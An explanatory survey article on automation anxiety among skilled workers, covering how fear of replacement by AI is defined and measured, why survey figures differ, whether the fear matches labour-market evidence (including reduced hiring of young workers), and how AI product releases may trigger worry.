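# Automation anxiety among skilled workers: fear of replacement by AI, professional identity and the choice to retrain

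## What automation anxiety is and how it is measured

Automation anxiety is the worry that a machine will take over one's work or make one's skills worthless. For most of its history it mainly affected factory and clerical workers, but since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 it has spread among people whose work depends on knowledge and judgement. Psychologists, economists and polling firms study it with such different methods that published figures for the United States in 2026 range from about one in ten workers to nearly two in three adults.

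Business Insider's *Inside AI's Transformation of Software Engineering Jobs* (2026) describes Amy Surrett, a software engineer in Greenville, South Carolina. In January 2026 she used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, to build a payment feature for a client. The work took a little over an hour instead of the two or three days she would have needed by hand. She estimated that AI wrote 5 to 10% of her code in mid-2025 and 80 to 90% a year later. "It felt like the point of no return," she said.

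Surrett still had her job when she said this, and she was getting more done than before. But her view of what came next had changed, both for her and for an industry she had entered only in 2022. Her worry is mild, since she also thinks she knows things about good software that a newcomer with the same tool does not. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) quotes another software engineer who was "pretty much 24/7 concerned about losing my job eventually" to AI. This is own-job fear, the belief that one's own job is at risk from AI. Automation anxiety is a little broader, because people who expect to keep their jobs can still fear for their skills. Surrett said that she now does less of the work herself, "so it feels less productive".

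The worry is much older than computers. From 1811 English textile workers, the Luddites, broke the machines they blamed for falling wages and the decline of their trades. John Maynard Keynes wrote of "technological unemployment" in 1930, and thought that no people could look forward to an age of leisure and abundance "without a dread". In 1964 the United States set up a national commission on automation, which two years later attributed the unemployment of the time more to weak demand than to machines. The fear now reaches the most educated workers. Bracha, Hagler and Tang (2026), in *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, analysed two surveys of American household heads for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. In December 2024 no respondent with a doctorate or a professional degree was worried about losing their job to AI. A year later 14% of those with doctorates and 11% of those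 with professional degrees were. Each survey drew on a panel of about 1,300 people, so these groups are small and the exact percentages are unreliable.

### Neighbouring fears

Several other states of mind get mixed up with automation anxiety, and each can occur alone.

Job insecurity is a perceived threat to one's job, or to its valued features, from any cause. A museum curator can feel it because the city is about to cut its culture budget, without thinking about AI at all. It rises and falls with the economy. In the polls that Gallup (2023) tabulated, the share of American workers worried about a layoff rose from 15% in August 2008 to 31% in August 2009, during a recession unrelated to automation.

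Technostress is strain from using technology. Researchers usually trace it to five sources. *Algorithmic anxiety* (2026), a University of Johannesburg study of online discussions, lists them as too much work arriving through the technology, its intrusion into private time, its complexity, its constant change, and the fear that it will replace the user. A hospital pharmacist who answers system alerts at midnight suffers from technostress even if her job is safe. The fear of replacement is called techno-insecurity, and it overlaps almost completely with automation anxiety. A total technostress score therefore partly reflects automation anxiety, but it also includes strain from the other four sources.

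Anxiety about learning AI is different from fear of being replaced by it. A tenured law professor who knows her job is safe may still dread the faculty's AI training session because she expects to look slow in front of younger colleagues.

General job fear is the belief that AI will destroy jobs in the economy, regardless of whose jobs they are. A retired engineer who has no job to lose can still have this fear.

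Automation anxiety can also occur without worries about job security, technology or the economy. Suppose a radiologist has a permanent contract in a hospital that cannot fill its vacancies. She handles software easily, learned the new AI tool in an afternoon, and expects the economy to create plenty of work. She still worries that in ten years nobody will need her skill in reading scans, which took her fifteen years to develop.

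General job fear is by far the most common of these, and the best recent measure of it comes from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), a survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026. Pew asked what AI will lead to in the United States "over the next 20 years". Seventy-one per cent answered fewer jobs, 5% more jobs, and 10% not much difference, while 14% were not sure. The share expecting fewer jobs was up from 64% in August 2024. It rose most among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%, and they caught up with the middle-aged; among people aged 65 and over it was 63%. In the same survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 37% in 2021, when the question was worded somewhat differently.

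The jobs question doesn't mention worry or the respondent's own work, and a person can expect fewer jobs in 20 years and welcome the change. The gap between general and personal beliefs is clearest when the same people answer questions about both, as they did for Bracha and colleagues. In December 2025, 10% of workers were concerned about losing their own job to AI, up from 5% a year earlier, while 60% expected AI-related layoffs or a smaller workforce in their industry. In trade, manufacturing and transportation, the two shares were 3% and 65%. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) found the same split among software professionals, with 62% of respondents disagreeing that AI tools would replace their role within five years and 54% expecting the job market to shrink over the same period.

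Workers can consistently expect layoffs in their industry and expect to keep their own jobs. If an industry is going to shed a tenth of its workers, everyone in it can correctly expect layoffs, and nine in ten can correctly expect to stay. Some of the gap between the two beliefs may be wishful thinking, but the gap is evidence of self-deception only if the losses people forecast for their industry are too large for all those who expect to keep their jobs to be right.

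### Threat and coping

Research on the psychology of stress can help explain why one programmer worries about being replaced by AI while a colleague at the next desk does not. The standard account comes from *Stress, Appraisal, and Coping* (1984), by the American psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman. They argue that stress comes from how a person appraises an event rather than from the event itself, and that this appraisal consists of two judgements.

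In the primary appraisal, a person judges whether an event threatens them. If they find it irrelevant or welcome, the appraisal ends there. Otherwise they may see harm already done, harm still to come, or a chance to gain something by effort, which Lazarus and Folkman call harm, threat and challenge. Automation anxiety falls under threat because the loss has not happened yet.

In the secondary appraisal, a person judges whether they can cope with the situation. They consider what they could do, whether it would work, and whether they are able to do it. This last judgement is close to what psychologists call self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can handle a particular task or demand. People feel stress when much is at stake and their means of coping seem inadequate. Despite its name, the secondary appraisal matters as much as the primary one. People make the two together and revise both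 as they learn more.

Jason Young, an engineer of 30 years whom Business Insider also interviewed, shows such a revision. A couple of years earlier he "felt very threatened" by AI agents. After working with them, he decided that the essence of his job had always been understanding the problem, not writing code. This changed his primary appraisal, because the work AI could take over was no longer the work he valued. Surrett's relative calm rests more on her secondary appraisal. She accepts that the tool has changed her job, and counts on her knowledge of software and her skill with clients. Anthropic (2025) interviewed its own staff and quoted an employee who felt optimistic in the short term but thought that AI would eventually "make me and many others irrelevant". This employee's secondary appraisal, of whether they can cope, depends on how far ahead they look.

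The model implies that two people facing the same technology can differ greatly in how much they fear it, and that a worker's fear can fall either because they see less danger or because they feel better equipped to handle the same danger. Its weakness is that these two judgements are hard to separate in practice. People who feel able to cope will often report less threat, so an answer to "are you worried?" usually reflects both. Few surveys measure them separately. The study of software professionals comes close, with separate questions on each. In that study, 21% saw a threat that their role would be completely automated, and 84% believed they could acquire the skills to integrate AI into their work.

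### Exposure, upskilling and reskilling

To compare a worker's fear with the technology itself, researchers usually measure the AI exposure of the worker's occupation. This is the share of the occupation's tasks that AI could do (theoretical exposure) or is seen doing (observed exposure).

The most widely used theoretical measure comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. They went through the task lists of American occupations and counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for it, with no loss of quality. In the middle version of their score, a task counts fully if the model alone could do this, and half if the model would need additional software built around it. If a hypothetical occupation has 20 tasks, and the model could do this for six tasks alone and for another eight with additional software, the occupation's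 exposure is (6 + 8/2)/20, or 50%.

Anthropic computes observed exposure from usage records, as the percentage of a job's tasks for which people use Claude, its AI model. An occupation can score high on the theoretical measure and low on the observed one because of regulation, habit, an employer's ban or a preference for a competitor's product. In Anthropic's survey of 81,000 Claude users, people in occupations with higher observed exposure expressed more fear for their own jobs.

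Neither measure gives the probability that a worker will lose their job. Surrett's tool writes most of her code, which puts the coding part of her work near the top of any exposure scale, but her employer still needs someone to decide what to build and to check the result. If a task takes half the time, a firm may employ half as many people to do it, or it may order twice as much of the work.

A worker can respond to exposure by upskilling or reskilling. Upskilling means learning new skills, here AI tools, to stay in one's occupation, while reskilling means learning new skills to move to another. A programmer who learns to supervise several coding agents at once is upskilling, and one who trains as a physiotherapist is reskilling. *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws the same distinction for people who have not yet started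 work. It examines whether "AI job replacement anxiety" pushes students to become more adept with AI tools, to change their field of study, or both. In terms of appraisal, upskilling relies on being able to cope with the threat in one's current occupation, while reskilling is an attempt to avoid it.

### Psychological scales

Psychologists measure automation anxiety by asking people how strongly they agree with a set of statements. The best-known set is Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang's AI Anxiety Scale (2019). Its 21 statements cover four kinds of anxiety: about learning to use AI, about AI replacing jobs, about people misusing or failing to control AI, and about humanlike machines. A typical statement about learning is that getting to know all the functions of an AI product makes the respondent anxious. One about replacement is that the respondent fears AI will replace someone's job.

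Because the statement refers to "someone", agreeing with it expresses fear about jobs in general, and the retired engineer could give it the top mark. Other statements in the same group concern becoming lazy or dependent on AI, which is a separate worry. When a researcher adds up all four groups, a law professor who dreads the training session may get the same total as a translator who expects to lose her living.

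David Brougham and Jarrod Haar's short 2018 scale uses four statements to measure awareness of replacement by smart technology, artificial intelligence, robotics and algorithms (STARA). The statements concern the respondent's own position, for instance that they personally worry about their future in their industry because such technology is replacing employees. This more personal approach comes much closer to measuring automation anxiety. But the scale mixes belief with feeling, since one statement is only that the technology could replace the respondent's job, and a person two years from retirement might agree with that without worrying.

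Neither scale specifies a time frame, so agreement that AI could take one's job may refer to next spring or to 2045. Neither yields a probability that could be checked against later events, and neither has a generally accepted cutoff for anxiety. Both were developed before ChatGPT, when respondents asked to imagine AI might well have thought of a robot. They barely measure fear that a skill will lose its worth, as distinct from fear of losing the job. The scales are useful for ranking people within one study or testing whether fear correlates with something else, such as burnout, but they cannot establish how many workers are afraid.

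Some researchers analyse what people write unprompted instead of using questionnaires. The Johannesburg team collected 1,454 Reddit comments about AI and job loss and ran two standard sentiment-detection programs on them. VADER classed 52% of the comments as positive, while BERT classed 51% as negative. The team interpreted this as optimism on the surface with anxiety beneath. A simpler reading is that at least one of the programs misjudges sarcasm and context, a known failing of such tools. The percentages alone don't show which reading is right.

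### Why the headline figures differ

Four survey figures for automation anxiety from the past year look hard to reconcile. Anthropic (2026), in a public survey separate from its study of Claude users, found that 64% of Americans worried about job loss from AI. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, Gallup, 2026) reported that 27% of workers worry that technology will make their job obsolete. *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* (Makridis, Gallup) reported that 19% think their job is somewhat or very likely to be eliminated within five years. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) measured perceived risk, the probability that a worker gives to losing their job to AI within a stated time, and found a mean of 20% over two years.

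| Result | Question | Who answered, and when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% worried | Flag each of 20 possible harms from AI that concerns you personally, then rate your worry on a five-point scale; "somewhat worried" (2) or higher counts | Americans aged 16 and over, November–December 2025 | Anthropic |
| 27% worried | Are you worried or not about this "happening to you, personally, in the near future": "That your job will become obsolete because of technology" | US workers, August 2026 | Saad; wording from Gallup's 2023 poll |
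| 19% somewhat or very likely | How likely is it that your job will be eliminated within five years "because of new technology, automation or artificial intelligence"? | US workers, first quarter of 2026 | Makridis |
| 20% on average | How likely is it, as a percentage, that generative AI will cost you your job within two years? | US workers, March 2026 | Hartley and colleagues |

The 64% is high partly because Anthropic counted every answer except the lowest on its five-point scale as worry. Bracha and colleagues also used a five-point scale, for how far people shared the worry that they would lose their own job to AI, but counted only the top two answers and found 10%. Anthropic's respondents also included students and retired people, for whom job loss from AI mostly affects other people. Respondents chose from a list, which prompts concerns that they might not have raised themselves. In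 Anthropic's study of Claude users, which asked open questions, one in five voiced concern about economic displacement.

Gallup's two questions are about the respondent's own job, which lowers the percentages. Neither is limited to AI, so a warehouse manager who expects robots to take over the job can say yes to both. "Obsolete" can describe a job that still exists in name but no longer requires the skill, which "eliminated" cannot. Most of the 19% chose "somewhat likely", since only 3 to 4% of workers said "very likely" in most of Gallup's surveys from 2023 to early 2026.

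The time horizon matters as much as the wording. When Gallup (2017) asked workers the elimination question in May 2017, 13% thought elimination likely within five years and 26% within 20. Pew's 71% therefore partly reflects its 20-year horizon, as well as its subject, the whole American economy.

The same person can count as worried in one survey and unconcerned in another. Anthropic would count a hypothetical tax adviser as worried if she put her risk at 25% over two years and occasionally felt uneasy about it. On the Boston Fed's scale, she might circle 2 and count as unconcerned. Gallup's obsolescence question allows only "worried" or "not worried", and her answer may change from week to week.

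The mean of 20% needs the most care because it is easily misread as a share of people. If five out of ten workers put their risk of losing their job at 2%, four at 25% and one at 90%, the mean is 20%. Yet only one of them thinks job loss is more likely than not, and half see almost no danger. The median is 13.5%. If all ten had judged their chances correctly, two on average would lose their jobs, as the mean implies. The mean would also be 20% if every worker answered 20%, but then none of them would expect to lose their job and none would feel safe.

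The actual answers resemble the first group more than the second. Among workers who do not use AI in their jobs, 53% told Hartley and colleagues that their risk was below 5%. Among those who do use it, 40% put their risk below 5% and 10% put it above 50%.

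## Whether the fear matches the risk

If workers' mean perceived risk of 20% is accurate, one in five of them will lose their job to AI by March 2028. Economists who have compared this forecast with what has happened to jobs since the release of ChatGPT have found hardly any sign of AI layoffs, but some evidence that young people are having more trouble getting hired.

### What workers expect

Hartley and colleagues surveyed 25,146 American workers in six quarterly waves from December 2024 to March 2026. About 7,500 of them used generative AI at work. The researchers didn't ask about perceived risk in the first wave, and in the next four they asked only people who used AI at work. In the last wave, in March 2026, they also asked the other respondents, except those who had never heard of generative AI. The 20% average therefore depends on a single wave and can't show whether the average worker's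 fear has risen.

Workers who use AI in their jobs put their risk at 25% on average, and the others put it at 18%. Among users of the same broad occupational group, age, gender, race and education, each additional ten hours of use a week goes with 3.2 percentage points more perceived risk. The median user spends five hours a week with AI, so someone who spends 15 hours puts the risk only about three points higher on average, which is small compared with the differences between individual workers.

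Fear also varies with what people use AI for. Hartley and colleagues divided users into a more fearful and a less fearful half and compared their uses. The more fearful half was less likely to use AI for writing (33.9% against 48.5%) and more likely to use it for programming (16.9% against 12.8%) and technology design (18.9% against 12.9%). They suggest that people who draft text with AI see their own work go faster, while people who watch it write code see it perform a task at the core of their occupation. If they are right, workers learn how replaceable they are by using AI.

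The task figures are weak support for this. The survey had no question about which tasks were central to a respondent's job, and the comparison of the two halves does not control for occupation. Marketing agents are among the heaviest users of AI for writing, which is central to their work, and those who use AI put their risk at 38%, compared with 26% for software developers. The survey reached only 14 marketing agents, so their figure is very rough. Speaking and equipment maintenance were also more common uses in the fearful half, though AI is not about to take over equipment maintenance. The figures on hours come from comparing different people rather than following the same people over time, so they can't show whether heavy use causes fear or frightened workers practise more.

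### Job loss from all causes

Hartley and colleagues show how large 20% is by comparing it with the risk of losing a job for any reason, but they give more than one figure for that risk. In their introduction, they report that workers put their own risk at 16 to 18% a year. In a later section, they give 13% for 2024, from a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey, and cite a government household survey showing that 16% of workers actually lose a job within a year.

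All these figures cover one year, while the 20% covers two. If the annual risk r stays constant, the two-year risk is 1 − (1 − r)². A two-year risk of 20% therefore corresponds to an annual risk of 1 − √0.8, or about 10.6%.

| Risk | One year | Two years, at a constant annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss to AI, as workers perceive it | 10.6% | 20% |
| Job loss from any cause, as workers perceive it (later section) | 13% | 24% |
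| Job loss from any cause, as workers perceive it (introduction) | 16–18% | 29–33% |
| Job loss from any cause, actual | 16% | 29% |

Over the same period, the perceived risk from AI is lower than every figure for job loss from all causes, but the paper's conclusion describes 20% as slightly above the actual two-year rate. With 16% losing a job in the first year, this could be true only if fewer than 5% of the remaining workers lost theirs in the second.

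Even in the corrected comparison, AI accounts for between three-fifths and four-fifths of all expected job loss, a large share for a cause that barely existed four years ago. Workers may expect total job losses to rise far above their 2024 level, or they may have answered the question about AI without considering how it fits into the total. The all-cause figures come from surveys of other people in other years, so they don't show which explanation is right.

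### Job postings and layoffs

If AI were already displacing workers, occupations with high AI exposure should have done worse since November 2022 than occupations with low exposure. Hartley and colleagues test this with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that job postings for paralegals fell by 12% after ChatGPT's release and postings for roofers by 10%. The common fall probably reflects the economy, and only the extra two points could be due to AI. The study makes this comparison across 85 groups of occupations at once, with the equation

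y = α + δ + β(D × Post) + ε

In this equation, y is the outcome for an occupation in a given month, α captures the occupation's permanent differences from others, and δ captures anything that affects all occupations that month. D is the occupation's exposure, Post is 1 from December 2022 and 0 before, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient β measures how much better or worse exposed occupations did after the release.

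When two occupations differed by ten percentage points in expected AI use, which corresponds to about 30 points in exposure, the more exposed one had 2.7% fewer job postings. The share of its workers who became unemployed each month was 0.14 percentage points higher, on a base of about 1.1%. Neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero.

Given its margin of error, this null result rules out a relative fall in postings of more than about 8% and a rise in the monthly flow into unemployment of more than about 0.37 percentage points. But a rise of 0.37 points on a base of 1.1% would be an increase of a third. The data therefore rule out a collapse of employment in exposed occupations, but not a considerable rise in layoffs.

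Hartley and colleagues got a different result in one check, when they replaced theoretical exposure with Anthropic's observed exposure. Postings then fell by a statistically significant 11% for the same ten-point difference. The researchers discount this result because firms that were already cutting costs may have been the quickest to adopt AI. That could be so, but theoretical scores may also hide a real effect, because they count many tasks that nobody yet gives to AI.

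A larger difficulty is that the data on job postings end in February 2025 and the data on layoffs in November 2025, whereas the workers who answered in March 2026 were asked about the next two years. So the abstract's statement that the fears "are not borne out" can mean only that they had not come true before most respondents were asked. Hartley and colleagues concede in their conclusion that they cannot tell whether workers are foreseeing real losses or misreading their experience with the tools.

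### Young workers

An average over all workers can hide large changes in a small group. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. They too found no widespread displacement. Total employment in their sample grew by about 6% from November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. (The sample contains only firms that survived the whole period, which makes growth look better than it was.)

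Since 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the rest. The exposed occupations therefore employ about 19% fewer of these workers than they would if they had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The shortfall is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them rather than as an aid.

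The shortfall comes from reduced hiring. Fewer young people are entering exposed occupations, while the rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen at least as much there as elsewhere.

It is less certain that AI is the cause. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, reviews studies that found postings for exposed jobs began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT, when interest rates were rising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that adjusting for an occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes their estimate, and that the shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after rates had peaked. Education is a more serious problem for their argument. Young workers' employment fell 18 points further in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves that gap to 9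 points and leaves it only marginally significant. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be especially good at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as descriptive, and note that the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data.

France shows a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022. Contract terminations had also fallen, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. An Irish government report,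 described in Gizmodo's *AI Is Starting to Show an Impact in Early Career Jobs*, also found that employment had adjusted mainly through hiring and entry.

Canada is the exception. Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) explains that hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. One would expect a weak economy to cause such a general decline. The Canadian findings do not refute the American ones, but they show how easily a bad job market for beginners can be mistaken for an effect of AI.

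These results are compatible with the null result of Hartley and colleagues. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even a large fall in their employment hardly changes the average across all ages. A fall in hiring also doesn't show up in layoff figures.

### Whether the fear is irrational

The absence of mass layoffs is the usual ground for telling workers that they worry too much. International Center for Law & Economics' *The AI Jobs Panic Is Still Waiting on the Evidence* makes a case of this kind, citing among other things Danish records that show essentially no effect on pay or hours in 11 exposed occupations. Put in full, the argument for calling the fear irrational goes like this:

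1. AI has not caused mass layoffs so far.
2. If AI were going to take a large share of jobs within two years, mass layoffs would already have begun.
3. Therefore the risk of losing one's job to AI within two years is small.
4. Workers put this risk at 20% on average.
5. A fear is irrational if it far exceeds the risk that the evidence supports.
6. Therefore the fear is irrational.

The claim that there have been no mass layoffs is sound, with small qualifications. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) reports a first round of redundancies attributable to AI, mainly in finance and IT, but adds that firms sometimes blame AI for layoffs they make for other reasons. Brookings makes the same point about American firms, where it is less embarrassing for a chief executive to blame AI than to admit having hired too many people after the pandemic.

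Predicting the next two years from the past is much harder to defend. Workers were asked about the future, and Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now* points out that earlier technologies took years or decades to show up in economic data, because businesses first had to reorganise around them.

A fear of job losses that are always still to come can never be proved wrong. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2022) describes a recurring story in which each new technology has not harmed workers yet but soon will. In its early 2019 survey of Americans and Germans, about 26% in each country were at least somewhat concerned that automation would make them unemployed within five years. Those five years ended in early 2024 without a wave of such unemployment in either country. If a technology takes a decade to change employment, workers' own estimate of a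 20% chance of losing their jobs to it within two years is too high.

Someone who shares the fear can argue that AI is improving faster than earlier technologies did, so its past effects are a poor guide to its future ones. Within a year, AI went from writing a small part of Amy Surrett's code to writing most of it, and the job postings in the Hartley study end before that year began. The ADP data, however, run to June 2026, and by then the most exposed occupations still employed more people than in 2022. A tool's abilities affect employment only when firms act on them, and DG Trésor considers adoption still modest. Modest adoption is reassuring about next year, but it also means much of the effect of today's tools may be still to come.

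The evidence on young workers supports a different objection, that "no mass layoffs" is the wrong test. A 23-year-old who can't get a first job as a programmer is worse off but doesn't appear in layoff statistics. One can reply that the survey asked people about losing the job they have, and that weak hiring of beginners does not make this more likely. But it does make losing a job worse, because a laid-off worker needs someone to hire them. Low separation rates may also partly reflect a shortage of other jobs, since separations normally include people who quit, and people quit less when they have fewer jobs to move to.

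The argument's definition of irrationality is also too simple, because how much people fear something depends on what they stand to lose as well as on how likely it is. Homeowners insure against fires that will probably never happen. A translator with a mortgage and one marketable skill can reasonably worry about a 3% risk. But high stakes don't justify calling that risk 20%, and an inflated estimate also does harm. Research that Hartley and colleagues cite shows that workers who expect to lose their jobs change their spending before any loss occurs.

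For people who already have jobs, the average forecast is probably too high. For it to be correct, AI would have to start displacing more than a tenth of workers each year, but neither household surveys nor payroll records show a general effect yet. Overestimating the danger is an understandable error when the technology changes this quickly. People trying to enter an occupation exposed to AI have much better grounds for fear, even if interest rates or an oversupply of graduates partly explain their difficulty finding work.

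### Whether evidence calms people

If workers overestimate the risk, telling them about the research might help. Arntz and colleagues tested this with an experiment in their 2019 survey of 5,147 people aged 18 to 55 who had a job or were looking for one. One randomly chosen group read that digital technology does not necessarily reduce employment, because it can make firms more competitive. The text cited a study of industrial robots in 17 advanced economies that found no change in total hours worked. A control group did not read the text.

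The information reduced general job fear by about 0.15 standard deviations, which put the average person who had read it at roughly the 44th percentile of the control group. People's fear for their own jobs fell slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. The sample was large enough that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would very probably have been detected.

The difference is more likely to have arisen because the information had little to do with respondents' own jobs than because they distrusted it, as 87% of those who assessed it considered it trustworthy. Total employment can stay the same when one bookkeeper is replaced and someone else finds work in another city. In the same survey, the correlation between general fear and fear for one's own job was below 0.1. Fear for one's own job was instead associated with personal circumstances, such as past unemployment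 and, in the United States, having a job made up of routine tasks or one whose skill requirements had recently fallen.

The calming effect on general job fear appeared only among people who had expected technology to lower the value of human work or leave it unchanged; optimists were less afraid to begin with. Concern fell among skilled workers and graduates but not among the least educated. The effect seemed stronger in the United States than in Germany, although the samples were too small to be sure. A second group read that robots had shifted work from less qualified to more qualified people. This had little effect, probably because most respondents already believed it.

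Arntz and colleagues questioned the American respondents again after four weeks, but could not establish whether the effect had lasted. The experiment also took place before ChatGPT was released and relied on evidence about robots, so a software engineer today might reasonably find it irrelevant. Even in 2019, the reassuring information did not change, on average, how willing people said they were to take further training, or to accept lower pay or switch occupations if they became unemployed.

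## How product announcements set off the fear

Arntz and colleagues showed people a text about robots that had little to do with the readers' own jobs. A product announcement can be much more relevant. When an AI company demonstrates a model reviewing a contract, a lawyer who reviews contracts for a living sees it do her work. Researchers have rarely measured workers' fear just before and just after an announcement, though it seems obvious that a demonstration like this would frighten the lawyer.

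### Releases, layoffs and first-hand use

What workers learn about the danger from AI depends on how they encounter it. Product releases and demonstrations show them what a tool can do under conditions its maker chose. When a chief executive says AI made a layoff possible, they learn what firms may do with the tool. They learn how it handles their own material by using it themselves, and the Hartley survey found that heavier users tend to see more risk.

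People lose their jobs to AI only if AI can do the work and their employer then decides to replace them. Suppose a graphic designer sees a 60% chance that AI will be able to do her work within two years, and a 10% chance that her employer would replace her if it can. Her perceived risk is 0.6 × 0.1, or 6%. An impressive release might raise the 60% to 90%, and her risk to 9%. But if the head of a rival agency first announces that AI has let him dismiss half his designers, she may raise the 10% to 30%. Her risk is then 18%, and the same release raises it to 27%, an increase of nine points instead of three.

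These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a release frightens people only a little when they trust their employer, and much more after a run of layoffs blamed on AI.

### Threat first, coping later

The appraisal model suggests how a release could raise fear, and why the fear might last. What follows is a hypothesis.

When a paralegal watches a demonstration of automated contract review, she immediately sees a threat to work that looked safe that morning. She needs much longer to judge whether she can cope, because she learns almost nothing about this from the demonstration. She has to find out whether the tool can handle her firm's contracts, whether clients will accept the results, what work would be left for her, and whether she could learn to supervise the software. Her fear should subside as she finds out, but if another release arrives first, some of what she has worked out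 will no longer hold.

If releases come often enough, anxiety could become permanent even though no single announcement has a lasting effect. Suppose each release adds 10 points to a worker's fear on some scale, and half of any excess over the normal level wears off each month. If a fraction r of the excess remains when the next release arrives, the peaks approach 10/(1 − r) points above normal. With a release every six months, r is 1/64, so the fear has almost gone before the next one. With a release every month, r is 1/2, and fear builds up until it swings between 10 points above normal just before a release and 20 points just after.

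People may also get used to announcements, so that later ones raise fear less. A disappointing release could lower fear, and some workers will see a new tool mainly as an opportunity. Unlike these possibilities, the hypothesis predicts that perceived threat will jump within days of a release, confidence in coping will recover only later, and fear will fall in quiet periods. If fear climbs steadily without jumps, or if perceived threat and confidence in coping change together, the hypothesis is wrong.

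Some evidence suggests that releases change what people expect of AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looked at predictions on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, around major model releases. Some forecasts of when AI would reach a given ability moved earlier, while others did not change. But these forecasters were predicting technical progress, not the future of their own jobs.

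### The sell-off of February 2026

On Friday 30 January 2026, Anthropic announced 11 plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its AI agent for office tasks. One was for legal work and covered contract review, compliance tracking and the sorting of non-disclosure agreements, according to Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*.

The following Tuesday, shares in companies that sell information and software to professionals fell sharply. Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) reported a fall of nearly 18% for Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw. RELX, another provider of legal information, fell 14%, and LegalZoom, an online legal service, fell 19.7%. Mike Archibald, a portfolio manager in Toronto, said the market sometimes reacts before investors have examined the facts.

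Later events seem to fit the hypothesis. Analysts soon argued that investors had overreacted, and S&P Global quotes one who called the market's doomsday scenario for software companies "extremely overblown". On 20 February, three weeks after the plug-ins, Anthropic unveiled a tool that finds and repairs security flaws in software, and shares in security companies fell. Four days later it announced plug-ins that connect to the products of companies such as Docusign and Salesforce instead of bypassing them, which suggested how the threatened companies might live with the technology. *Claude Cowork plugins trigger a SaaS stock selloff* reports that software shares then recovered part of their losses.

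The plug-ins were not the only cause of the sell-off. Thomson Reuters had already lost about 22% of its value in 2025, and RELX shares had been falling since the previous February. Only some of the investors Reuters cites considered Anthropic the main cause.

Share prices are also a poor guide to workers' feelings. They reflect expected profits, and a tool that harms Thomson Reuters may help the lawyers who buy its services, if they can now get contract review for less. Lawyers can't sell ten years of training the way investors can sell shares in seconds, so there is no reason to think both adjust at the same speed. The episode shows that a release can alarm an industry's investors within days, but it doesn't show whether lawyers were alarmed.

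### Gallup's yearly question

Gallup has the longest series on workers' own fear, having asked Americans since 2017 whether they worry that technology will make their job obsolete. Its *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* covers the years up to August 2023. Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026), a Malaysian news report, gives the breakdown for August 2026. The 2025 figure follows from Saad's report of a seven-point rise over the past year.

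| Year | All workers | College graduates | Other workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 13% | – | – |
| 2021 | 15% | 8% | about 24% |
| 2023 | 22% | 20% | 24% |
| 2025 | 20% | – | – |
| 2026 | 27% | 29% | 25% |

Worry among graduates has more than tripled since 2021, while among other workers it has barely changed. Graduates used to be much less worried than other workers, but are now slightly more worried. The 27% is the highest figure in the series. In 2026, more than a third of workers under 45 were worried, compared with a fifth of older workers.

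The rise between 2021 and 2023 is the best evidence that ChatGPT, released in November 2022, frightened skilled workers. Gallup also asked about layoffs, lower pay, shorter hours, reduced benefits and jobs moving abroad, and none of these worries grew significantly over the same period. General gloom about the economy would probably have raised some of them. The contrast with workers without degrees, a rough comparison group, is what one would expect if software that writes text and code mainly alarmed people who do that for a living.

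But there was no reading between 2021 and 2023, so the rise could have begun before ChatGPT. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) dates the deterioration from early 2022, and graduates may have noticed it. Worry about ordinary layoffs stayed steady, though, which fits less well with that explanation.

Over the next two years, worry went from 22% in August 2023 to 20% in August 2025, a difference small enough to be chance, although AI companies kept releasing new models. Andrews and Farboodi studied 15 major releases from 2023 and 2024 alone. If each release had added some lasting fear, the figure should have risen.

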